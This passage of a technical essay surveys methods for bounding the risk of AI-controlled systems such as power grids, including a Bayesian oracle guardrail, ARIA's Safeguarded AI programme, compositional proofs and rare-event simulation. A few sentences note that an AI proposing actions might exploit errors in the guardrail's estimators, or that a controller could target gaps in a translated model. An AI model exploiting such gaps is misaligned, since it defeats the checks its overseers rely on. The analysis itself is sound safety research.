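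Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and decision-making, changes the updating rule. For each distribution, it records what the plan would have earned in the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. In the urn example, this includes the chance that blue would have paid. In the worst case, the first bet is still worth 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the person sticks to the plan.

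The theory also allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For instance, a learner could assume that every second reading from a sensor is accurate and assume nothing about the others. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually require one of the hypotheses to describe completely and correctly how the data arise, which is hard for any model of the real world to do.

### More priors, or many runs

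Bayesians can express doubt about a prior without leaving ordinary probability, for example by adding another layer to the model. In the accident example, the analyst might give equal weight to the logarithmic prior and to the one that spreads probability evenly over the range. The mean is then about 3.2 in 10,000, which is above the limit. The logarithmic prior would need a weight of at least 84% for the mean to pass. The extra layer is useful if data can shift the weights, as records from many sites can in a hierarchical model. For an accident that nobody has observed, the layers still average out to a single distribution, so analysts mostly end up arguing about the weights instead of the prior.

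Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst runs the model with several priors and reports how much the answer changes. This already works in any PPL. With the two priors above, it would give 1.4 and 5 in 10,000, so a regulator would see that the verdict depended on the prior, but not that a third prior could give 10 in 10,000. To get a bound from this, the analyst must find the worst answer across a class of priors, as in robust Bayesian analysis. That means working with a set of distributions, even if the software handles them one at a time.

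### Bounds from cautious but plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail assigns Bayesian weights to a collection of theories about the world and updates them as data arrive, but it does not average the theories' predictions. In the earlier reservoir example, averaging two models put the chance of a flood at about 11 in 100,000. A guardrail that relied on the most pessimistic plausible theory would instead use the second model's figure, 100 in 100,000.

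To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight. A theory stays on the list if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk given by any theory on the list is at least the true risk at all times and for all actions. If the second reservoir model is true and started with a weight of 10%, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.005. With α just below that limit, the second model stays on the list unless its weight falls below about 0.5%.

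This result does not require the data to be independent. For independent data from a fixed process, a simpler method is to choose the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted risk. With enough data, that theory's risk estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The list can also protect against mistakes that the data cannot yet reveal. A theory about when harm happens and a theory about when sensors record harm make the same predictions as long as the sensors work. Data from working sensors cannot distinguish the two theories, but with a small enough α both are likely to stay on the list. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

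The main assumption is that the true theory is in the collection and starts with some weight. This is a strong assumption, because a very small starting weight could make the method too cautious. If the true theory started with a weight of 1 in a million, a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure would need an α below 1 in 20 million. The list could then include many improbable theories, and any one of them could block a harmless action.

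Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a toy experiment. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one based on the ordinary Bayesian average. Because each theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the guarantee applies only if α is below that value, which is close to the end of the range where the guardrail blocks almost every action.

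The experiment was small enough to calculate with every theory. For a realistic model, Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the weights and search for the cautious theories. The theorem does not cover the errors those networks make, and an AI system that proposes actions might learn to exploit those errors.

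## Can existing languages join models of different kinds into one world model?

The second gap that the founders of Safeguarded AI see in existing languages is in joining models together. Engineers can already describe each part of an electricity grid, but they use different mathematics for the generators, the switches, the demand and the software. Existing tools can simulate this mixture, but they offer much less help with using a proof about one part in a model of the whole grid. The new theory offers a way to do this, but its published results cover one kind of system at a time.

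### Several kinds of model in one grid

Suppose a power station fails on a grid that normally runs at 50 hertz. Demand now exceeds supply, so the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. A differential equation gives the initial rate of the fall:

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS).

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply full power. If S is 30 gigawatts, H is 4 seconds and the grid loses 1 gigawatt, the frequency falls by about 0.2 hertz per second.

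At that rate, the frequency would reach 48.8 hertz after about six seconds. Suppose relays start to disconnect customers at that point. A relay is either open or closed, so its model needs discrete states. Demand varies randomly, software decides which reserve stations to start, and a neural network might control a large battery that can slow the fall. The battery has to act before the relays do, and its action changes the frequency that both respond to, so nobody can work out the risk of a blackout by studying these parts separately.

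In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad and Lynch (2023) gave the operation of power stations and storage as one example of decisions that need several kinds of model. They complained that the best models often have no definition apart from their code, which may run to "more than 100,000 lines of mathematically ill-specified Python". They wanted a precise mathematical definition of the full model, even if no computer could solve it, so that engineers could measure how far a faster approximation departs from it. They expected the research to supply "decades of work", with useful results along the way.

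### What ARIA asked researchers to build

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) held a workshop in Birmingham in March 2024 to choose research questions for the programme. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) called existing languages such as Modelica and DTDL "not adequate" to express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers. Modelica describes physical systems with equations, and DTDL describes devices and how they are connected. Neither is a probabilistic programming language (PPL). PPLs are designed to express probabilistic models, so only the complaint about proofs applies to them.

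A month later, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of work on the theory and invited each team to solve one important piece of the problem. Under its call for proposals, the eventual language or languages should be able to express "many, if not all" of a long list of systems. The list includes differential equations with and without noise, Markov processes (in which the next state depends only on the current one), games, hybrid systems that mix continuous change with sudden jumps, and Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that compete for shared resources. A model of a grid could need all of them, with the Petri net describing repair crews and spare parts.

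ARIA also listed the uncertainties to combine, the ways to join models, and the relationships between models that users should be able to prove.

| What ARIA asked for | Meaning | Example from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: probability | Outcomes have known chances | Daily variation in demand |
| Uncertainty: nondeterminism | Outcomes have no stated chances | An attacker's next move |
| Uncertainty: partiality | A process may fail to give a result | A solver that finds no workable flow of power |
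| Joining: modes | A system switches between regimes | A line that is in service or disconnected |
| Joining: parallel systems | Systems must agree where they meet | Two regions that share a line |
| Joining: input and output | One system sets the parameters of another | Weather that determines solar output |
| Relationship: exact simulation | Two models behave identically | A relay's design and its code |
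| Relationship: sound abstraction | A simpler model allows everything the detailed one does | One large generator that stands in for 50 real ones |
| Relationship: approximation | Two models differ by at most a stated amount | A reduced network whose frequency stays within 0.05 hertz of the full network's |

The language should also support reasoning about the inside of a neural network with 100 million parameters. If an operator changes one component, only a small part of the proof should need to change. ARIA put more weight on short descriptions than on fast computation.

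ARIA's call listed programs in a PPL among the systems the new language should cover, and noted that these include large language models. It also welcomed "generalisations of probabilistic programming" as a way to build the language. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), one funded project planned to embed other formalisms in quasi-Borel spaces, or the reverse. Researchers developed these spaces to give PPLs a sound mathematical meaning, so part of the "new mathematics" extends the foundations of the tools that Kaufmann and Leventov want to use.

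An ordinary PPL already meets some of the requirements. An if-statement can switch a power line between modes, and a program can pass the output of a weather model to a model of solar panels. Keeping the power flow between two regions consistent across their models is harder, because neither model determines the flow alone.

Suppose two teams build independent models of a flow, and in each model the flow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 megawatts. The models are then joined by requiring the two flows to be equal. If the program requires their difference to be 0, the probability of a flow above 80 megawatts is 20%. If it requires their ratio to be 1, the probability is 36%. The results differ because exact equality between these two continuous quantities has a probability of zero, so the answer depends on how the program approaches equality. Davidad and Lynch mention this difficulty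 as a reason why probabilistic models lack a simple rule for joining.

A modeller can avoid the problem by adding the physical equation for the line, so that the program calculates one flow from the state of both regions. This works with existing tools, but the two teams must share the relevant variables, not just their final distributions. Modelica handles shared variables well but has no comparable support for probability. A combination of existing languages might be enough here.

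### Joining systems without losing what was proved

The programme's theorists mostly use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and what stays true when they do. In their approach, each system has an interface, the part that other systems can observe or influence, and a wiring diagram shows which interfaces connect. The theory provides a rule for calculating the joined system and a way to compare a detailed system with a simpler one.

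The main framework comes from the Topos Institute and its British affiliate. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) put systems, their connections and the comparisons between them into one structure. They work out two examples in detail, Petri nets with open interfaces and deterministic Moore machines, which are simple devices that have a state, show an output and change state when they receive an input. Topos is building ideas from the theory into CatColab, a platform for collaborative modelling. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis cites CatColab as an environment for "formal, interoperable, conceptual modeling". A conceptual model of a grid would show how its parts affect each other, but a risk estimate also needs rates and a calculation.

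To carry a proof from the parts to the whole, the theorists use assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1985. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. For a Moore machine, an engineer has to prove two statements:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

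Suppose the battery's controller assumes the frequency is between 49 and 51 hertz and guarantees the battery never supplies or draws more than 20 megawatts. The rest of the grid assumes the battery stays within 25 megawatts and guarantees a frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Each guarantee satisfies the other side's assumption, so the two models can be joined.

The argument works even though each side relies on the other, because a Moore machine's current output depends only on its current state. If both sides start in safe states, both outputs meet their guarantees. Both inputs then meet their assumptions, so both next states are safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

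Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove that for a broad class of systems, such guarantees still hold when the systems are joined. They also prove that if a simple model is safe and correctly represents a detailed one, the detailed one is safe too. An operator could use this to prove that a simple model of a substation is safe and apply the result to the detailed one.

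Capucci and Myers's most substantial example concerns differential equations. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting point, somewhat like stored energy. If an engineer can show that the function falls whenever the system is away from that point, they have shown that the system is stable without solving the equations. Capucci and Myers's version allows for outside disturbances and tracks how much of the fall each connection uses up, an amount they call the slack.

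Two regions of a grid can each be stable on their own but unstable once connected. Suppose a disturbance in either region alone would shrink at a rate of 100% of its current size per minute. Once the regions are connected, each disturbance also adds to the other at 40% of its own size per minute. The total disturbance then falls at 60% per minute, so the joined grid is stable. If each added to the other at 120% instead, the total could grow at 20% per minute, although neither region had changed. A certificate for each region is therefore not enough, and the engineer also has to check the slack between the rate at which each disturbance shrinks and the rate at which the other region adds to it.

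Engineers already knew that systems with this kind of stability remain stable when connected in series. Capucci and Myers use this result as their worked example and contribute a general rule that produces such results. The same framework covers ordinary Moore machines and partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts on incomplete information about a random system. But each type of system has its own version of the rules, and Capucci and Myers built the version for differential equations separately because it did not fit the general construction. They do not join a differential equation to a discrete switch, and they leave practical software to future work.

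The results also do not yet give a yearly probability of a blackout. The stability certificate shows that the frequency returns to normal after a limited disturbance, but not how often larger disturbances will occur. Capucci and Myers hope to extend the theory to supermartingale certificates, which put an upper bound on the probability of failure by using a quantity that does not rise on average.

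The rule for joining random systems assumes that machines running side by side draw their random changes independently. If a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the modeller must add the storm as a separate component and connect it to both. Even a correct joining rule cannot reveal a shared cause missing from the model, as with the two sensors in the fog.

An engineer would also need to prove that the battery's controller, a neural network, meets the 20-megawatt guarantee. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* shows how to split this kind of proof into smaller ones by computing assumptions that connect sections of the network.

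### A mixed language from air traffic control

Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs), a language that covers much of the grid, have existed since the early 2000s. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory developed them to estimate the probability of a mid-air collision. Safeguarded AI is now building on this work (ARIA, 2026, *SDCPNs*).

A plain Petri net has tokens that sit in places, and transitions that move them. In Everdij and Blom's version, each token also carries data, which can change according to a differential equation, with or without random noise. A transition can fire after a random delay, at a rate that can depend on the data. It can also have a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition fires. For the grid, a token could represent a power line and carry its temperature, which would follow a differential equation. A guarded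 transition would disconnect the line when the current was too high, and the line's failure rate would rise with its age.

ARIA's examples come from industry. One models eight trucks that share two service bays, two technicians and a stock of spare parts. Each truck's brakes, engine and tyres wear at rates that depend on the road and weather, and its breakdown rate depends on its most worn part. Another models liquid nitrogen deliveries and starts as a plain Petri net without times or probabilities. In one variant, the supplier sends more nitrogen after the customer has used 8 units. If enough boils away, the tank can be empty before the customer has used 8 units, and then the supplier never sends more. An analyst can find this deadlock by checking which states are reachable, even if it is so unlikely that a simulation would almost never show it.

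These nets count against the broadest form of the claim that existing vocabularies are inadequate. About 20 years before the programme, they combined continuous motion, noise, discrete decisions and data for a quantitative safety case. In 2004, Everdij, Klompstra and colleagues used a closely related kind of net to specify systems of several agents piece by piece. A universal PPL can describe the same processes, since a program can draw the random delays, solve the equations and check the guards, but a Petri net's restricted form makes it easier for software to analyse than an arbitrary program.

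According to ARIA, its problem differs from air traffic control only in that neural networks replace human operators and procedures. That difference matters a lot for a proof, because analysts can turn a written procedure into transitions and guards, but a neural network has no written rules to translate.

### The programme's change of direction

The programme took the £18 million for its tools from a machine-learning award that it abandoned in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the skills the award was meant to develop without it. The tools would now also cover software, hardware and systems of many agents. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now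 use.

The theory work narrowed at about the same time. Many teams had been designing formalisms, and David Jaz Myers of Topos was supposed to integrate them all. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the mathematician John Baez called this "a huge job". He reported that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and were free to pursue whatever they liked. The main project kept software for programming with categorical concepts, Myers's theory of systems, and example applications such as Petri nets. ARIA lists 15 theory projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's work on learning theory, as closed. A project may close because its funding period ended, so the list does not show which ideas failed.

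In Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the meta-ontology is still meant to handle states with infinitely many dimensions, such as the voltage at every point along a transmission line, and to combine random, nondeterministic and deterministic change. One example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But the initial applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software, including a helicopter's, could withstand expert attackers. The thesis lists grid modelling as a possible later application, as the tools mature.

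In July 2026, Dalrymple, by then a technical adviser to the programme, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that the world-modelling work was "all theory for now". A thesis of several hundred pages was due in September, and useful tools were expected by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. Dalrymple named power grids among the systems the tools should handle. The models would let an AI system prove a limited claim, such as that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, rather than predict what happens next as a simulator does. Such a proof might rely on the total energy available, without following every storm.

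These changes don't show whether new mathematics is necessary. ARIA dropped the machine-learning award for a reason unrelated to modelling languages. But the choice of cybersecurity makes the programme a weaker test of its original claim. A firewall is mostly discrete software, so the programme could verify one without any way to join differential equations, random demand and neural networks. That would show that AI can help produce proofs at scale, but it would leave the grid problem unsolved.

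A sympathetic commenter on *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) wrote that much of the project combines existing methods, and that the innovation is "mostly in doing all of it at once". If so, the dispute is more about whether a shared foundation is worth building than about whether the methods exist.

### Simulators and translations

Engineers could instead connect the programs they already have, as Etalumis did in particle physics. They would not have to express these programs in the same mathematics. For example, a grid operator could write a PPL program that draws the weather and demand, runs a power-flow simulator, passes the frequency to the relay software and the neural controller, and records whether customers lose power.

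The connections between simulators can still introduce errors. If the simulators exchange values every 100 milliseconds and an overload lasts 30 milliseconds, the relay's software would detect the overload in only 30% of cases, while a real relay might react every time. The modeller can shorten the interval to 10 milliseconds or have the power-flow simulator report every overload as it happens. Both fixes are routine, but someone has to know that short overloads matter.

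Different vocabularies cause another problem. The engineers' model might describe a disturbance by its full record of voltages and frequencies, while the model that a regulator uses has only "blackout" and "no blackout". Kaufmann and Leventov would have someone write a translation between the two. The translation can itself be a small probabilistic model, and the modeller can state how much it loses. If it gives the wrong answer in at most a fraction ε of years, then

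P(real blackout) ≤ P(blackout in the translated model) + ε.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the translated model gives a risk of 0.4 in 10,000. To stay within the limit, the translation can be wrong in at most 0.6 of every 10,000 years. If the modeller compares it with the detailed simulator on 1,000 randomly drawn years and finds no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on its error rate, ε, is about 30 in 10,000, far too high. About 50,000 simulated years without a disagreement would be enough. That could be practical if each simulated year takes little compute, though the test doesn't check whether the simulator matches the grid.

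A translation with a stated loss is very close to the approximation that ARIA asked for, in which two models differ by at most a known amount. The main difference is how the modeller establishes that amount. Random comparisons estimate how often the translation fails under the conditions the program draws, whereas a proof covers every condition in the model. The comparisons may be good enough for ordinary weather and demand. But an attacker, or a neural controller trained to score well in the simplified model, could find the rare conditions in which the translation fails, and the estimate of ε would no longer apply.

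The two approaches also differ in what the operator must redo after a change. If the operator installs a new controller in one of 500 batteries, connected simulators require running the whole model again to estimate the blackout risk. With assumptions and guarantees, the operator only has to prove that the new controller meets the old guarantee of 20 megawatts. But if the best provable guarantee is 30 megawatts, the proof for the whole grid fails, because it assumes no more than 25. The new controller might still be harmless in practice, and a simulation could suggest that it is, but the operator would need a tighter proof or a grid that can tolerate 30 megawatts.

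## Can the risk be computed once the model is written?

A finished model of a power grid implies a definite yearly probability of a blackout, but someone still has to calculate it. This can be practically impossible for a model written as a short program, yet easy for one with thousands of variables. The difficulty depends mostly on how the model's parts are connected and how rare the harm is, but also on whether the regulator will accept an estimate or wants a guarantee.

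### Hard cases and easy ones

Computer scientists often study how hard inference is in Bayesian networks. In these models, arrows connect the variables, and the probabilities of each variable depend only on the variables that point to it. For example, "storm" might point to "line down". The obvious way to find the probability of a blackout is to add up the probabilities of every combination of values that leads to one, but fifty on-off variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

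Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains why. A network can encode any satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Each value becomes a coin flip, and a final variable is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

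Approximation is also hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within a fixed margin is NP-hard. Dan Roth later showed that estimating it to within a fixed factor is as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle.

Practical models are often easier to compute because their variables are less entangled. Treewidth measures this entanglement, and is 1 for a network shaped like a tree. For on-off variables, the standard exact method takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps, where n is the number of variables and w is the treewidth. A network of 1,000 variables takes about 2 million steps if its treewidth is 10, but about 2 × 10¹⁸ if it is 50. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) shows that low treewidth is the only restriction on a network's shape that can guarantee fast inference. The proof relies on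 a standard assumption about complexity and on a hypothesis about graphs that mathematicians have since proved.

A hierarchical model of the AI controller's sites is easier to compute because the sites are connected only through the shared parameters. A grid in which each line affects its neighbours is more interconnected, which makes it harder. Exact computation is manageable when a network has low treewidth, meaning that its structure is close to a tree. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) reports that random networks lose this property while they still have few connections. Real data may be easier to handle than random networks, since *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that a model with capped treewidth loses little accuracy in describing real data sets.

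Inference can also be easier if a variable's causes can change its probabilities only by a limited ratio. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, trace the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and their fast randomised method needs this ratio to be limited. A circuit breaker that fails with a probability of 1 in a million on calm days and 5 in a million in storms has a ratio of 5, which the method can handle even though both probabilities are tiny. A relay that always opens below 48.8 hertz and never opens above it has an infinite ratio. Safety models contain many such rules, including every AND gate in a fault tree, so the method offers them little help.

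### How many runs a rare event takes

If the analyst only wants to know how often a model leads to harm, with no data to condition on, the simplest method is to run it many times and count. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that the accuracy of this method does not depend on the number of variables or on how complicated the combinations that cause failure are. It depends on how rare the failure is. To estimate a small probability p with a relative error of δ, the analyst needs about

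N = 1/(pδ²)

runs. For a 10% error this is 100/p, or 100 million runs if p is one in a million and 100 billion if it is one in a billion. If each run takes a second, 100 billion runs would keep 10,000 processors busy for nearly four months.

Showing that the risk is below a limit can take less work than estimating it. If 3 billion simulated runs produce no failures, the rule for failure-free testing gives a 95% upper bound on the risk of one in a billion. The same processors could finish those runs in three and a half days. This works only if the true risk is well below the limit, since otherwise some runs will probably fail.

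A hierarchical model can multiply the number of runs needed. One set of runs that draws new parameters each time is enough to estimate the average risk. But a regulator may also ask how likely the true rate is to exceed the limit, and the analyst then needs a separate estimate for each plausible setting of the parameters. With 1,000 settings and 100 million runs for each, the total is again 100 billion.

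### Two ways to save runs

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a grid blacks out if three generators fail on the same day, and each fails independently with a probability of 1 in 100. The true probability of a blackout is one in a million. The analyst could estimate it as follows:

1. Raise each generator's probability of failure in the simulation to 1 in 2.
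2. Run the simulation. All three generators now fail in about one run out of eight.
3. Give each blackout a weight, its real probability divided by its simulated one. Here this is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million.
4. Average the weights over all runs, counting a run without a blackout as zero. The result is about one in a million.

This takes about 700 runs for a 10% error, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. Existing probabilistic programming languages can apply the same idea to a simulator, much as Etalumis steered simulated particle collisions.

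Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose the blackout happens when the grid's frequency falls below 48.8 hertz. In subset simulation, a method closely related to splitting, the analyst would:

1. Simulate 1,000 days and rank them by their lowest frequency.
2. Keep the worst 100 and note the frequency that separates them from the rest, perhaps 49.7 hertz. About one day in ten gets that low.
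3. Make small random changes to these 100 days until there are 1,000 simulated days, rejecting any change that takes a day back above 49.7 hertz.
4. Rank the new days, keep the worst 100, and repeat until many of the days end in a blackout.

If reaching a blackout takes six stages and a tenth of the days pass each one, the probability of a blackout is one in a million. To estimate that probability with a 10% error, subset simulation needs roughly 120,000 runs by Beck and Zuev's formula, about 800 times fewer than plain simulation. At one in a billion, it needs about 270,000 runs instead of 100 billion.

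Splitting in the strict sense copies a simulated day when it crosses the threshold and tries different continuations. Beck and Zuev note that this version cannot handle uncertain parameters, because every copy must keep the parameters of the original. For a hierarchical model, the analyst would therefore need the version that makes random changes.

### Routes that the simulation misses

Both methods save runs by concentrating on the failures the analyst expects or has already found. Suppose the grid can also black out because of a software fault, with a probability of 3 in a million, and the analyst leaves that probability unchanged in the importance sampling. The fault then has a 0.2% chance of appearing at all in 700 runs. The analyst would almost certainly report a risk of 1 in a million, with an estimated error of about 10%, when the true risk is 4 in a million.

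Beck and Zuev demonstrated this with the Lorenz system, a set of equations from a model of fluid convection. The system failed if random disturbances pushed it outside a certain boundary, which could happen in two opposite ways. They ran each method 100 times.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 3.4 in 1,000 | 17% |
| Importance sampling aimed at both routes | 3.4 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
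| Importance sampling aimed at one route | 1.8 in 1,000 | 5.5% |

The wrong estimate had the smallest spread, so an analyst who judged the methods by their consistency would have chosen it.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a simulation can underestimate risk in this way even with one random input. Suppose a system fails if a disturbance is more than 5 standard deviations above normal or more than 4.5 below, and the simulation draws its samples around the upper threshold. It will estimate the risk at about 0.29 in a million, when the true risk is 3.7 in a million. Only about one sample in 10²¹ would fall below the lower threshold, so more computing would not reveal the mistake.

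Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can fail in the same way. If the software fault opens every breaker at once, the frequency may look normal until they open. The method would discard such days at the first stage because they did not look dangerous.

A search algorithm can look for the routes automatically, but it has to find failures before it can learn where they occur, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a test with three separate failure regions in which a standard adaptive method missed the third. Sampling extreme conditions more often made that region easier to find but did not guarantee finding it. With many random inputs, searching for every important route may take too much computation, according to *Over-Conservativeness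 of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021).

Arief and colleagues propose an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure and some safe cases, then estimate the probability of the whole region. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still valid. However, they can rule out missed failures only if making the conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. That assumption is plausible for wind load on a bridge, but much less so for a neural controller, which may handle a severe storm well and fail in an unusual mild one.

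### Intervals that enclose the answer

A risk calculation can give three kinds of answer. For a model of the grid, they might look like this:

| Kind of answer | Example | What could make it wrong, even if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled estimate | About 0.4 in a million, with an error of 10% | Bad luck or a missed route |
| Guaranteed interval | Between 0.3 and 0.6 in a million | A bug in the analysis software |
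| Checked proof | Below 1 in a million | A bug in the checker |

Sampling can handle very large models because the computer only has to run them. The other two methods must account for everything a model could do, so they are limited to much smaller models.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) presents Diabolo, a tool that computes guaranteed intervals. Its simpler method follows a loop for a fixed number of rounds. The runs that have ended by then give a lower bound on the probability of each result. The tool adds the probability that the loop is still running to get the upper bound. If half the remaining runs end in each round, about one in a billion is unfinished after 30 rounds.

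Diabolo's more advanced method also bounds averages and the probabilities of extreme results. It found bounds for 37 of 43 small test programs, taking no more than 3 seconds for each. In one case, it took 0.6 seconds to show that an average was between 0.5 and 1.5 in a billion. The true value was about 0.5 in a billion. Plain simulation would need about 200 billion runs to estimate a probability that small.

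The intervals are sometimes too wide to be useful. For a random walk in three dimensions, Diabolo took nearly five minutes to calculate that an average lies between 9.4 and 685,000. Diabolo also cannot handle continuous distributions, such as the gamma distribution for failure rates. An earlier tool can handle them, but it took 156 seconds to match an answer that Diabolo's simpler method found in under a millisecond.

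Guaranteed intervals can also expose mistakes in ordinary inference. The earlier tool's bounds showed that Pyro, a widely used PPL, gave wrong results for a program with a loop. Pyro's algorithm seems to assume that every run makes the same number of random draws, which was not true of that program. An analyst could test the software on small models with known bounds before using it on a large model.

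Larger programs are becoming feasible to verify. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) increased the size of a network protocol that could be verified from 5 to 25 participants, and the size of arrays from 5 entries to hundreds. Its tool works backwards through a program to find how the expected result depends on the starting state. In one example, the program flips a coin for each positive entry in a list and sets a number to zero whenever the coin lands heads. A list of 40 entries has about a trillion possible patterns of positive and non-positive entries. But the expected result depends only on how many entries are positive, so there are only 41 different answers, and the tool merges the cases that share an answer.

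The merging works because the entries are interchangeable. If each had its own probability, almost every pattern could give a different answer. Real equipment usually differs in age and condition, so a model of 40 power lines may shrink much less.

### Model checkers and learned certificates

A probabilistic model checker takes a description of a system and a precise question, such as whether the chance of a blackout within a year is below one in a million. It works out which states the system can reach and solves equations for the probability of reaching a bad one. Where the model leaves a choice open, such as an attacker's next move, the checker can find the worst case. This gives engineers some of what credal sets offer, in mature tools they already use. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports that engineers have applied the method to systems including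 airbags, railways and satellites.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states per model. This older analysis relied on regularities that let the software store many states together. More recently, *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) reports a 40-minute calculation on about 240 million states. Even a system of 33 on-off components has nearly 10¹⁰ combined states, and very low probabilities can further increase the computation needed.

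Certificates avoid listing the states. A certificate for a controlled system can be a function that gives every state a score and meets three conditions:

- The system starts with a score of at most 1.
- Every unsafe state has a score of at least 1,000.
- On average, the score never rises from one step to the next.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1 in 1,000, since a higher probability would push the average score above 1. For a limit of 1 in a billion, the unsafe states would need scores of at least a billion. A "reach-avoid" certificate also shows that the system is likely enough to reach its goal. *VeRecycle* (2025), which is about reusing these certificates after a system changes, notes that they are hard to construct by hand for complicated physics or neural controllers.

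Researchers therefore train a neural network to propose the function, and separate software checks the conditions. The check has to cover every possible state, often by dividing the space into small cells. With 100 cells along each dimension, the check needs 10,000 cells for a pendulum described by its angle and speed. It needs a trillion for a system with six dimensions, and a power grid has thousands. Dividing the space more efficiently can greatly reduce the number of cells, but a certificate for a whole power grid would almost certainly have to be built from certificates for its parts.

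### Proof for some situations, statistics for the rest

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose combining proof with sampling for robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems with a physical body. They think it is impractical to prove such systems safe in every situation and argue that explicit models like those Dalrymple and colleagues want are often too conservative to be useful. Engineers would instead prove safety for a limited set of situations and use statistics to bound the risk in the others.

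Proving that most trips are safe could greatly reduce the simulation needed. Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million, and engineers can prove that it never crashes on 99.9% of trips. All the crashes then happen on the remaining 0.1%, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the engineers can sample those trips directly, they need about 100,000 runs instead of 100 million.

For the unproved situations, He and colleagues require that

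observed failure rate + sampling error + scenario error + behaviour error < limit.

The sampling error comes from the limited number of runs. There is a scenario error if the simulation gets the frequency of dangerous situations wrong, and a behaviour error if the system acts differently in reality than in the simulation. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and the observed rate and the sampling error add up to 0.3 in a million. That leaves 0.7 in a million for the other two errors. If icy bends occur on 2 more trips per million than the simulation assumes, and the car crashes on half of those trips, the scenario error alone is one in a million, which is more than the 0.7 left.

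He and colleagues offer a roadmap and do not prove that any particular system is safe. They suggest ways to estimate the scenario and behaviour errors, but leave open how to obtain bounds tight enough for a very low limit. They mention the central limit theorem as a straightforward way to bound the sampling error, but the usual interval from that theorem has zero width if no run fails. The engineers would then need a different rule, such as the upper bound of 3/n after n runs without a failure.

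### Proofs written by AI

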